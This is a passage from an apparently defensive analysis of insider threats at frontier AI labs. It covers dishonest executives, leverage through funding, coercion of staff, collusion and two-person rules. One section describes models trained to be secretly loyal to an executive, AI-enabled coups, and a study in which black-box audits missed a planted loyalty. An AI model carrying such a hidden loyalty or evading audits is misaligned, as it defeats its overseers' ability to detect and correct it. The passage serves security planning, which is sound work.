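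Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow at intervals from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He told his handlers which Soviet officers were secretly working for the United States. He also searched the FBI's case records for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. For years the bureau investigated an innocent CIA officer instead, and it identified Hanssen only after obtaining material from the Russian side.

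An investigator at an AI lab could also check whether he was under suspicion, or steer an inquiry towards another team. A lab would find it harder to catch him the way the FBI caught Hanssen, because it is unlikely to have sources inside a foreign intelligence service and would depend on a government to warn it. Hanssen also had more than two decades at the FBI to do damage, and few people have worked in security at a frontier lab for even half as long.

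In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony.

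Sullivan had not helped the hackers get in, so he was not a spy or an accomplice to the theft, but his case shows that a head of security can control what everyone else learns about an incident. An outside regulator that relies on the company's account may therefore be relying on one person. With the guard in the 1993 Russian naval fuel theft, this makes three cases, far too few to show whether security staff are more likely than other employees to become insider threats.

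### Executives and exceptions

Sullivan was both an executive and a security officer. Other executives have less to do with alarms, but they can order exceptions, direct staff to grant permissions to other people, choose partners and overrule engineers who object.

The headquarters manager in the IAEA's example has to forge a delivery order, and a storekeeper might discover the forgery by calling headquarters. An executive at an AI lab may be able to issue a real order, which is harder to stop because an engineer who called the executive's office would only confirm that it was genuine. The lab needs someone to ask whether the order is justified, and that person must be able to refuse it without losing their job.

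Nuclear operators partly avoid this problem by relying on procedure instead of rank. The IAEA suggests a written procedure stating who may remove material from a storage vault, when, and how the facility authorises and records the removal. RAND recommends that labs require several people to approve each copy of the weights. This rule would serve the same purpose if it also applied to the chief executive.

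Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives "warrant particular scrutiny" because they face weaker constraints than other insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews of their actions. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff with direct access to training systems are less visible within the organisation. An executive who wants a copy of a model usually has to ask somebody for it, while an engineer may be able to copy it without telling anyone. Executives are therefore probably easier to catch in a crude theft, but harder to stop when the harmful act resembles company policy.

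The IAEA recommends matching the depth of trustworthiness checks to a person's access and authority, so that a network administrator faces more frequent checks than someone in human resources. By the same principle, a lab should check its chief executive more thoroughly than most of its engineers. A founder may never have gone through pre-employment checks. The IAEA also suggests that an operator might remove someone from management responsibilities while it reassesses them, but only the board could do that to a chief executive.

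### Organisational leverage

An outsider may be able to get access to a lab without recruiting anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an "organisational leverage attack", in which an adversary gains a financial or legal hold over a company through investments or grants that look innocent at first, and later uses that hold to force access. Their example, which did not concern an AI lab, is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, used legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets.

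Frontier labs could be vulnerable because they need so much money. A lab that spends $1.5 billion a month and has $6 billion in the bank would run out in four months. If it expects its next funding from one partner, and finding another investor usually takes six months, that partner could ask for things the lab would have refused a year earlier, such as technical briefings, desks for the partner's engineers or a copy of a model on the partner's servers. The executive who approves these requests may sincerely believe that the alternative is bankruptcy.

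His category depends on what he knew. If the partner hid its purpose from him, he is an unwitting insider. If he knew that the partner meant to steal the model and helped it, he is an insider adversary acting in collusion. If he suspected a risk and accepted it to keep the company in business, he may be neither, although the lab could still lose the model. The partner's engineers also become insiders once they have authorised access to the lab's systems.

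Personal vetting would probably miss this kind of pressure, because an executive with no debts, grievances or secrets can still run a company that is short of money. A lab would gain more from having its security team review each investment before anyone signs it, and from keeping funding agreements separate from technical access. It should also know how long it could survive if a partner withdrew.

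### Models with hidden loyalties

An executive could also misuse a lab's technology without any of it leaving the lab, by having a model built that is secretly loyal to him. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the LessWrong forum about this danger, draws heavily on a 2025 report about AI-enabled coups from Forethought, a research organisation.

Forethought argues that anyone who tries to seize power illegally has always depended on soldiers, officials and other subordinates, and that the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. That protection would disappear if AI systems could do these subordinates' work and obeyed one person. A leader would not need to own the systems openly if the models that a government or an army had already bought were secretly loyal to him.

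Banerjee and Aarne apply this to the heads of AI companies. Their warning is about later systems rather than current ones. They expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in capabilities, when executives might control systems that could transform society. A chief executive or chief technology officer could use such a model to influence policy and public debate, or deploy agents that served his own interests.

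They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen is the closest precedent because the deception was built into the product. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen sold the cars in the United States for years before outside researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. The case shows that a large company can hide a product's behaviour from its regulators, but it doesn't show how many executives would try to.

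An executive would at present need skilled helpers, any of whom might report the work. If it took ten people, and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 89 per cent. With two people it would be 36 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the real chances would probably be lower because an executive would pick trusted helpers. But automating AI research could make a report less likely by reducing the number of people who have to agree.

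### Is a chief executive an insider adversary?

A serious objection to treating any of this as an insider threat is that a chief executive has the authority to decide what the company builds, whom it works with and which risks it takes. A bad but lawful decision is a governance problem for directors, shareholders and legislators. If it were classed as an insider threat, security staff would have to investigate company policy, and anyone overruled on strategy could call whoever overruled them an adversary.

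Whether an executive counts as an insider depends partly on the definition. NPSA's old wording required "unauthorised purposes", so it might not cover a chief executive who decides which purposes are authorised, as some do. Martin and Mercer prefer a definition that requires only a harmful betrayal of trust, which can cover an executive who breaks no rule. The IAEA's definition covers criminal and unauthorised acts, and any others that the state determines to have an adverse impact on nuclear security, so the management of a nuclear plant cannot exempt an act by approving it. An AI lab that borrowed this definition would need an outside body, in place of the state, to decide which other acts count.

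Banerjee and Aarne admit that the boundary is unclear. News networks enforce editorial policies and social media companies moderate what people post, so there is precedent for a company giving its model a point of view. However, their definition of integrity rules out changes that are secret *or* unauthorised, so a change that the chief executive has approved can still violate it if he keeps it secret.

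A better test than secrecy alone is whether the executive exceeded his authority or deceived people entitled to know, such as the board, a regulator or a customer who asked. Secrecy alone is too broad, since every lab keeps legitimate secrets from the public. The better test is also close to the IAEA's category of the active non-violent insider, who works by stealth or deceit. The table applies it to four invented cases.

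| What the executive does | Within his authority? | Deceives people entitled to know? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a risky partnership after the board has heard the security team's objections | Yes | No | Governance problem |
| Openly orders staff to skip a required approval so that a product can launch on time | No | No | Breach of policy, without malicious intent |
| Passes on a partner's false request, believing it to be genuine | Yes | No | Unwitting insider |
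| Has a model trained to serve him personally and tells the board it is a routine update | No, though he may order training | Yes | Active non-violent insider |

The test doesn't work if the executive controls the board or if all the directors are part of the plan. There is then nobody inside the company left to deceive, and the victims are its customers or the public. "Insider adversary" poorly describes someone whose whole organisation is cooperating with him. Fraud law or regulation might still apply, but the lab's own insider threat programme could do nothing about it.

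### Who would notice

Security staff would normally be the first to notice a dishonest engineer, but they are badly placed to report a dishonest chief executive because their managers answer to him. A lab could give the head of security a direct line to the board and automatically notify a board committee of every exception to the rules on model weights. But directors usually work part-time and get most of their information from the executives, so they may not know which exceptions are unusual.

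Someone also needs to check on the security team. The IAEA recommends protecting records of access to sensitive information against modification, and allows for inspections by independent teams. For a lab, protecting these records would mean keeping a copy of the logs where neither the security team nor the executives could alter it.

Regulators could provide an outside check. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers submit evidence about their defences against insiders, mostly in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. This would help against threats from engineers and security staff, but less against threats from executives, who would presumably approve the submission, unless the regulator could also inspect the records and question staff directly.

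A hidden loyalty would be harder for outsiders to find than Volkswagen's software. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, audits of the test models' behaviour missed the loyalty, but inspection of the training data identified the planted examples. Outside auditors would therefore need to see the training data, which an executive at most companies can refuse to show them.

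## Where do violence and coercion fit?

A violent insider is willing to use physical force on other people. A coerced insider acts because somebody has threatened them, and may never hurt anyone. The two are easy to confuse because both involve force or threats, but a lab has to protect its staff from violent insiders and protect coerced insiders from whoever is threatening them.

### Why nuclear plans include violence

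Stealing uranium requires physically reaching it, and at many sites armed guards protect it. An insider willing to shoot a guard could let an assault team in, or hold a room for the few minutes the team needs. Once the attackers have left with the material, they don't need a password or further help to keep it. Some insiders are themselves guards who carry weapons on the job.

Whether an insider is violent affects how the operator should respond. The IAEA says operations staff may be able to deal with a non-violent insider, because it expects such a person to stop when challenged. It recommends treating a violent insider like an outside attacker. An unarmed colleague who questioned a violent insider could be killed.

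### What force would gain at an AI lab

The table compares three targets for a violent attack. Credentials are the passwords, keys and badges that give a person access to a system or building.

| Target | What force could gain | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Storage devices that hold weights, or the destruction of machines | Encryption, copies at other sites and the certainty that the lab will notice |
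| Office | Laptops, papers, hostages or a halt to work | Few complete copies of the weights, and many witnesses |
| Person with credentials | Whatever that person can reach, possibly from home | Rules that require other people's approval, and limits on outgoing data |

A 1-terabyte weight file fits on a pocket-sized drive, so raiders who reached the right storage device could avoid any limit on network traffic. If the lab had encrypted the device, they would also need the key. RAND warns that a patient intruder can get around encryption by leaving something behind that captures a password when a legitimate user next logs in. But the lab would presumably check or replace every machine after an armed raid, so this method would not work for raiders.

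RAND considers an armed break-in much costlier and riskier than quiet entry, because police may arrest the attackers and trace them to whoever sent them. In its example, attackers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data facility and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Such burglaries are a reason to protect data centres, but the stolen equipment was worth a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

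Destroying equipment would be easier than stealing weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. If sabotage is that cheap, an insider has little reason to fight the guards as well.

An insider with privileged computer access has even less use for force. The IAEA notes that physical barriers may not delay such a person, who might be able to compromise several separate systems remotely at once. Violence would be more useful to someone who needed a colleague's access. For example, an engineer who needed a colleague's approval to copy the weights could threaten that colleague, who would then be a coerced insider.

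### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

The violence and threats on record at AI companies in these two years appear to have come from outsiders. In the most serious case, in April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an exterior gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. According to the Associated Press' *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026), police detained a 20-year-old man less than an hour later at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had reportedly threatened to burn down the building.

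Police said the suspect had travelled from Texas to carry out the attack and was carrying incendiary devices and kerosene when he was arrested, according to 444's *Molotov-koktéllal támadt az OpenAI vezetőjének otthonára egy texasi férfi* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters. He faced up to 20 years in prison on an explosives charge and up to 10 more for possessing an unregistered firearm. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* adds that investigators reportedly found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior AI figures with their personal details. It also mentions a separate shooting at Altman's home, for which police detained two people, and says it was unclear whether the incidents were connected. In July a judge set a date for the first suspect's preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail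 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two earlier incidents involved activists. In February 2025 members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat outside it. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that one of them, a retired teacher, later served seven days in jail. The protesters were outsiders, and blocking a door is much less serious than attacking staff. In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI.

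The one alleged insider at OpenAI in this period, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is accused of hiding a recorder, which involved no force. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI said it had evidence he planned to place more devices around the building. If he did, that plan also relied on stealth rather than force.

### How much weight violence deserves

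Violent insiders deserve little weight in a lab's plans against theft, because stealth is almost always an easier way to steal than force, but they deserve more in its plans for staff safety. An employee who is caught in the act or has just been dismissed might attack someone without hoping to gain anything. Since a non-violent insider can become violent, a lab would be sensible not to have an investigator confront a suspect alone.

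An insider could also help someone else commit violence. An employee who gave an outsider an executive's home address or travel plans would be a passive insider, and the result could be much worse than the loss of a document. There is no public evidence that the suspect in the April attack got his list from an employee, but a lab should still protect its staff's addresses about as carefully as its technical secrets.

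Violence would matter more if governments came to see AI labs as military targets. Arnold argues that labs working towards advanced AI are already more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary companies. RAND suggests that foreign forces might one day attack strategically important models, as has happened to a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers seized data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Even in such an attack, most of the force would come from outside, and the lab's staff would be far more likely to act under threat than to make threats.

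### How a small favour becomes leverage

Coercion can lead to passive or active conduct. An engineer whose brother is in a foreign prison might be pressured into describing the lab's access controls, which is passive, or copying the weights, which is active. He would count as an insider adversary in both cases because he knows what he is doing. That label helps a lab work out which controls might catch him, but it is a poor guide to how the lab should treat him afterwards.

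RAND defines extortion as threatening a person with physical, legal, financial or other harm. The threat may also be against the person's friends or family. States can put people in jail, but RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. So a lab that expects extortion only from foreign intelligence services is too optimistic.

An adversary who has nothing to threaten a person with can create something. RAND describes the method in outline, and Sella Nevo explained it further in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published:

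1. The adversary makes friendly contact, often through work, while hiding who they are and what they want.
2. They ask for a small favour that breaks a rule but seems harmless, such as a copy of one unimportant file.
3. More requests follow, each going slightly further than the last.
4. When the employee refuses, the adversary reveals that the favours were serious, perhaps by admitting to working for a foreign intelligence service.
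5. They threaten to report the employee to the company or the police unless the favours continue.

The employee's insider category may change between steps. At the second step, he could be an unwitting insider who believes he is helping a friendly academic. After the fourth step he understands whom he is helping, so anything further he does makes him a coerced insider adversary.

The employee's position also gets worse with each request. After the first favour, he would have to admit to sharing one file that he should have kept private, but after the tenth he might be admitting to a crime. Nevo advises staff to keep to the rules even when a breach seems trivial, because someone can make it a big deal later. An employer that dismisses people for a first minor breach gives the blackmailer a stronger threat.

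### Relatives abroad

Threats against relatives can work on an employee who has done nothing wrong. Nevo said that some countries make people cooperate by jailing or even torturing their family members, and that he thought the vast majority of employees would give in. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families. It also cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles around the world on an unparalleled scale.

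Governments call such conduct transnational repression when a state uses it to silence or control people abroad, often members of its own diaspora. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that China had threatened and coerced the relatives of people it wanted to return, and had arrested some relatives in China for leverage. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official leave New Jersey and return to China. The people behind the campaign had brought his elderly father from China to warn him in person.

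The threat in that case was meant to bring a man home, not to get a company's secrets. None of the known insider cases at AI labs involves a proven threat to a relative. But the same kind of threat could be used to get secrets, and a researcher's family might not know why the police had started visiting them.

### Visas, debts and private secrets

Immigration status can make someone vulnerable to coercion. Their own government may refuse to renew their passport while they are abroad, and the country where they work may tie their right to stay to their job. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A blackmailer who threatens to have her dismissed threatens her right to stay in the country as well as her salary, and she may be more afraid to tell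 her employer than a citizen would be.

Debt alone is a weaker form of pressure, since a person who owes money may only be tempted by a bribe. It becomes coercion when the lender threatens harm. The distinction matters because a lab could help an employee repay a lender who makes threats, but it can't remove everyone's wish for more money.

Blackmail can also depend on a secret that has nothing to do with work. John Vassall was a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s. Soviet agents photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. He passed them secret documents until his arrest in 1962, though he also took their money. The photographs gave the agents power over him mainly because his own government would have punished him.

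Travel creates another risk. RAND notes that states often get into people's devices at airports, sometimes under the guise of a security inspection. In one of its examples, US border officers detained a NASA employee returning from Chile and pressured him into letting them search a NASA-owned phone. Lending employees an empty laptop for a trip would leave them with much less to hand over.

### When identification does not deter

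The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified. That is plausible for someone who wants money and hopes to keep his job, but someone who believes a relative will die if he stops has a reason to carry on even while cameras are recording him.

An insider who is almost certain to be identified may still steal under coercion. In a robbery in Belfast in December 2004, a gang took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and sent both men to work as usual the next day. The officials helped remove about £26.5 million from the bank's cash centre, even though everyone there knew who they were.

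It also shows that the two-person rule gives little protection if a gang can find out in advance which two officials it needs. A lab could have software randomly choose the approvers for each copy of its weights. If the software chose two of 20 qualified people, an adversary who had coerced two of them would have a 1 in 190 chance that it picked both for a given request. A waiting period before copying begins would give frightened employees and their colleagues time to raise the alarm.

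Deterrence through logs and cameras is therefore much less useful against coercion than measures that make the act impossible for one person. Nevo recommended arranging access so that no individual or small group could take the weights. This may protect the staff as well as the model, since an adversary has less reason to threaten someone who cannot do what the adversary wants. But it only protects the staff if the adversary knows about the rule and believes it.

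### Duress signals and safe reporting

A duress signal is a prearranged sign that lets a person under threat ask for help while appearing to obey. Some alarm systems accept a second code that seems to switch the alarm off but alerts the police. At an AI lab, a signal could alert a small response team and slow a transfer without displaying a warning. It would have to look ordinary to a coercer standing beside the employee, and the response would have to avoid provoking the coercer. Staff would need to practise using the signal, and only a few people should know how the lab responds.

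Such a signal is meant for an emergency that lasts minutes or hours, and would do little for a researcher whose parents have been threatened for months. She needs someone she can tell without losing her job, and preferably more than one person, since a dishonest member of the security team might be involved. One contact could be outside the company, such as a lawyer or government counterintelligence officer.

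The IAEA recommends encouraging staff to report intimidation, and suggests that operators consider helping employees with financial, medical or psychological difficulties. It also allows operators to reduce an employee's access temporarily when her circumstances change. A lab could combine these measures by suspending a threatened employee's access while keeping her pay, position and visa sponsorship. She could then truthfully tell the adversary that she can no longer reach the model weights. If she lost her salary along with her access, the next employee to be threatened would probably not report it.

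Colleagues may notice that something is wrong before the employee says anything. Nevo said there was a lot of evidence that when someone is compromised, some of their colleagues usually suspect it, so it matters whether they report their suspicions. They are more likely to do so if they think the company will help their friend. Asking staff to watch for "suspicious" colleagues may produce fewer useful reports than asking them to tell someone if a colleague seems frightened.

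A thief who is caught could abuse safe reporting by claiming that somebody had threatened him. A lab could promise leniency to anyone who comes forward before it has discovered a breach, and examine later claims on their merits. It would still have to accept some doubtful cases. After the Belfast robbery, prosecutors charged one of the two officials, Chris Ward, with taking part in the crime. Their case collapsed in 2008 and he was acquitted. Employees have little reason to ask for help if they expect to be treated as suspects even after a gang has held their families hostage.

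### Is suspicion based on nationality fair?

The argument for considering nationality is that some states can threaten employees' relatives far more easily than others. Unlike a rival company in California, a government that controls the police where an employee's mother lives can arrest her. Many top AI researchers come from China, so a lab that ignored this risk could leave many of its staff without help.

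However, nationality is a poor way to identify staff who are under pressure. A lab cannot tell from an employee's nationality whether they have close relatives abroad, whether those relatives are already safe somewhere else, or whether anyone has threatened them. A citizen born in the United States may have grandparents in a country whose government uses such threats, and a recent immigrant from that country may have no family there.

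Suppose 500 of a lab's 2,000 employees share a foreign nationality and a government is coercing two of them. If the lab treated all 500 as suspects, it would be wrong about 498. It would also pay less attention to the other 1,500, any of whom might be vulnerable to a criminal or a different state. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any form of coercion that affects only a few people.

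In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised for the way the government had treated him. Lee had copied restricted weapons data onto portable tapes, which was a serious breach, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to another country. Some Asian American academic groups then urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories.

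More recent evidence comes from universities. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics. The department ended it in 2022 after critics said it encouraged suspicion of people with Chinese backgrounds. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who chose to answer may have been more worried than those who didn't, and the results may not apply to AI labs. Even so, employees this afraid of the authorities seem unlikely to volunteer that a foreign government has contacted them.

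Official language in the Alfozan case could add to that fear. The Department of Justice announced his arrest under the headline *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which gives his nationality but not his job. Prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence of espionage. Foreign ties can still be relevant to a particular decision. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" when they asked the court to detain him. A court can test whether a defendant's own circumstances would let him flee abroad, but his nationality alone is not evidence of why he might have hidden a recorder.

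A fairer policy would set access by role and ask everyone with sensitive access the same questions, such as whether anyone could put pressure on them or their family. The lab would use the answers mainly to offer protection. The policy would still affect immigrants more than other staff, because more of them would have something to disclose. If honest answers often led to worse jobs, people would learn to answer dishonestly.

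Labs may not be able to make this choice alone. Arnold wants federal vetting and clearance for staff who work on high-risk models, and the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes vetting to government standards. Under US clearance rules, officials already consider whether foreign relatives could expose someone to pressure, although they are supposed to weigh the details of each case. Under such a system, a researcher with parents in China could lose access to the most sensitive work without having done anything wrong. The lab could still tell her why, find her other work of equal standing and keep helping her if she were threatened.

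## What changes when insiders work together?

A coerced insider always has a partner, the person making the threats. Collusion can also begin with money, a shared cause, or a plan both sides made before the insider applied for the job. Each partner can supply access, authority or knowledge that the other lacks. Partners can also defeat safeguards that depend on one employee checking another.

Partners in collusion know that they are helping with something malicious. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge may not have known that Ding was doing anything malicious, in which case the two did not collude. An insider who can deceive a colleague gets help without the risk of revealing the plan, so a lab that looks only for conspirators will miss some of the people who help a thief.

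### Bribery and shared causes

Martin and Mercer argue that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs them. The group can supply technical help and may already have a use for what the insider takes, whereas an engineer who stole a model alone would still have to find a buyer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put bribery and willing cooperation in the same category because the insider agrees to help in both cases. Their examples come from espionage, and none involves an AI lab. One is the 2023 arrest of US Navy sailors accused of sending information to China for bribes. One of them, Wenheng Zhao, admitted taking nearly $15,000. An engineer at a frontier lab would probably want far more, but a state could pay him millions of dollars and still spend much less than developing a similar model would cost.

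An insider who believes in the adversary's cause may not want money. Rodney Wilkinson worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant while it was under construction. He took its plans to the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid, and then agreed to attack the plant himself. Four mines exploded there in December 1982, before the reactors started running, and nobody was hurt. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes explosives placed directly on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel.

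Wilkinson was a passive insider when he handed over the plans and an active one when he planted the mines. He was probably still non-violent in the IAEA's terms, because its violent category concerns force against people. An insider at an AI lab might act out of loyalty to a country or a belief that no company should control the technology.

Personal relationships can serve the same purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that people working for intelligence services have pursued long romantic relationships to get information. They think AI researchers are exposed to this because the field is small and its members meet at the same events.

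### Placing a trained candidate

In candidate placement, an adversary trains someone and helps them become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as costly but highly effective. An intelligence service that does it on a large scale may have trained its agents long before it took an interest in a particular lab.

Job interviews are poor protection because they mainly test whether an applicant can do the work, and a well-trained agent can. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. The company caught him after his new laptop began loading malware. A more patient agent might have done the job well for years before trying anything suspicious.

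Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turn against their employer after joining. This is consistent with the British study, in which 6 per cent of cases involved deliberate infiltration. But a trained agent is probably harder to catch than an angry employee, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher.

RAND sets out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, and the third includes screening new staff. At the fifth, people with access to certain insights need government-standard clearance, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a more direct but still imperfect defence. At the fourth, they rely mainly on compartments to limit what a planted employee can reach. An intelligence service that has placed one agent might place another in a different compartment. The two would not have to know about each other, because their handler could combine what they sent.

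### Roles that complete each other

The most useful partner is often someone with a different job. The table gives examples.

| Partners | What each contributes | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and infrastructure engineer | The researcher knows which model or method is worth taking, and the engineer can copy it | Approval by a third person |
| Infrastructure engineer and security analyst | The engineer copies the file, and the analyst closes the alert | Review of the alert by another analyst |
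| Executive and infrastructure engineer | The executive supplies a business reason, and the engineer makes the copy without questioning it | Approvers who do not report to the executive |
| Two engineers with the same permissions | One makes the request, and the other approves it | Random choice of approver |
| Hiring manager and planted candidate | The manager overlooks gaps in the application, and the candidate takes the job | Screening by people outside the manager's team |

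The illustrative scores for access, authority and knowledge explain some of these pairs. The researcher scored 2 for access, 1 for authority and 3 for knowledge, and the engineer scored 3, 2 and 2. Together they have 3, 2 and 3, a stronger combination than either has alone.

The scores are less helpful for the other pairs. Adding a security analyst to the researcher and the engineer would not raise any of their combined scores, although the analyst could stop anyone from noticing the theft. Two engineers with identical scores also have the same combined score as one engineer alone, but together they can satisfy a rule that requires two people. An assessor should therefore list the steps in a theft and ask who could carry out, approve or report each one.

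When insiders divide a malicious act between them, each person's part can look ordinary. Suppose a researcher reads about a model she does not work on, and a week later an engineer makes an extra backup of it. They have different managers, and neither act would normally cause concern. The IAEA warns that signals that seem insignificant individually may indicate a malicious act when investigators examine them together. A lab could look for such combinations by reviewing everything that happened to one valuable model in a month, as well as what each employee did.

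Catching one of the insiders may not end the danger. The IAEA considers a non-violent insider neutralised once the operator has identified him. But if he was working with a security analyst, that analyst may now be helping with the investigation.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out or approve a sensitive action. At a nuclear facility, the IAEA expects both to have an unobstructed view of each other and of the material. Both also need enough training to recognise an incorrect procedure, so a guard who doesn't know what a normal transfer of uranium looks like would be little use as the second person. They also need a way to report an incorrect procedure in time for someone to prevent a theft.

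At an AI lab, the second person usually sees a request on a screen. To have anything like an unobstructed view, he would need to see and understand which file the engineer wants to copy, where it is going and why. He would also have to check before the copying starts, because an engineer with an unrestricted connection could finish within minutes, and reading the log the next morning would be too late.

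The third level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes threshold cryptography, which splits control of a digital key among several people. A lab might give shares to five people and require any three of them to cooperate to use the key. One dishonest holder could not use it alone, and the lab could keep working if two holders were ill. Requiring all five would protect better against collusion, but a single absence could stop the work.

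Choosing the approver at random can help against coercion, and it also makes collusion harder. If an engineer has one accomplice among 19 possible approvers, he has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the accomplice on a given request. But if he can cancel the request and try again, his chance over ten attempts is about 42 per cent. The lab should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and should look into repeated cancellations.

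The rule also takes time. If a lab required a second person's approval for 400 actions a day, and each took ten minutes to check properly, the checks would occupy more than eight people full-time. One-minute checks would take far less time, but the approvers would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. It would be better to apply the rule only to a few important actions, such as copying full weights or switching off monitoring.

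### How many malicious people might there be?

This illustrative example extends Nevo's calculation from one thief to two. Suppose *n* people have access, and each independently has a probability *p* of 0.1 per cent of being malicious. The probability that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability of exactly one, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, gives the probability of at least two.

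| People with access | At least one malicious person | At least two malicious people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Increasing the number of people with access from 100 to 1,000 makes it between six and seven times more likely that at least one of them is malicious, and about 57 times more likely that at least two are. The second increase is larger because the number of possible pairs grows about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500. Broad access therefore weakens the two-person rule as well as increasing the risk of a lone thief.

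These figures are not the probability of collusion, because two malicious people in a company of 1,000 may never meet, may want different things, or may have jobs that give them no way to help each other. They also have to discover each other's intentions without giving themselves away, and an engineer who asks the wrong colleague for help could be reported.

Suppose a dishonest engineer asks one colleague after another, and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing and a 30 per cent chance of reporting him. He would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reported him. He would improve his chances by choosing a close friend or someone with a known grievance, or by hinting at the plan first. A lab where people find it easy to report an odd conversation would reduce them.

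### When independence fails

The calculation is least reliable when the same cause affects several people. A foreign intelligence service might approach a whole team. A round of dismissals or a bitter argument about the company's direction could anger many employees at once. Friends who joined together may also trust each other more than they trust the company.

Suppose the 100 people with access are completely reliable in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year something gives each of them a 2 per cent chance of becoming malicious. The average chance per person is still 0.1 per cent a year. But the chance of at least one malicious person in a given year falls from 9.5 per cent to about 4.3 per cent, while the chance of at least two rises from 0.5 per cent to about 3 per cent.

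A lab that has had no trouble for several years could be underestimating the risk of collusion. It could reduce the risk by choosing approvers from different teams, who are less likely to share a manager or a grievance. RAND's fourth level also requires staff to report certain relationships, which could help a lab avoid pairing two people who are close. This requirement would be intrusive, and some couples would probably not report their relationship.

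An outside handler makes it easier for insiders to work together, because they don't have to find each other. The handler can approach people whose jobs complement each other and tell each of them only what to do. But if one of them reports the approach, the lab may be able to warn the others.

### Testing protection against collusion

The IAEA recommends testing protection against credible scenarios, including, where appropriate, ones in which insiders collude with each other or with outsiders. The operator chooses a target and a type of insider, lists the actions needed for a theft or sabotage, and works out which protective measures the insider would meet at each step. The insider may take these steps months apart or in an unexpected order, so a simple timeline may not be useful.

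Scenarios are much harder to develop when a second insider is involved. The IAEA says that developing enough of them is challenging because there are so many combinations of access, authority and knowledge. It suggests that operators may do better to evaluate measures that help prevent collusion, such as compartmentalisation and surveillance.

A lab with 2,000 employees has almost two million possible pairs, but only 15 kinds of pair if it sorts employees into five groups by role, including pairs from the same group. The security team could take one target, such as a full copy of the weights, and ask whether each kind of pair could get it without a third person noticing. This would miss employees with unusual permissions, so the team should also consider them individually.

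Testing may show that the easiest solution is to limit when people have access. The IAEA recommends giving people access to critical areas only during their own shifts. An AI lab could likewise give engineers access only while they are on call. Two insiders working together would then need to be on duty at the same time, and a manager could make that harder by changing the rota, even without suspecting anyone.

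### Should a lab plan for collusion at all?

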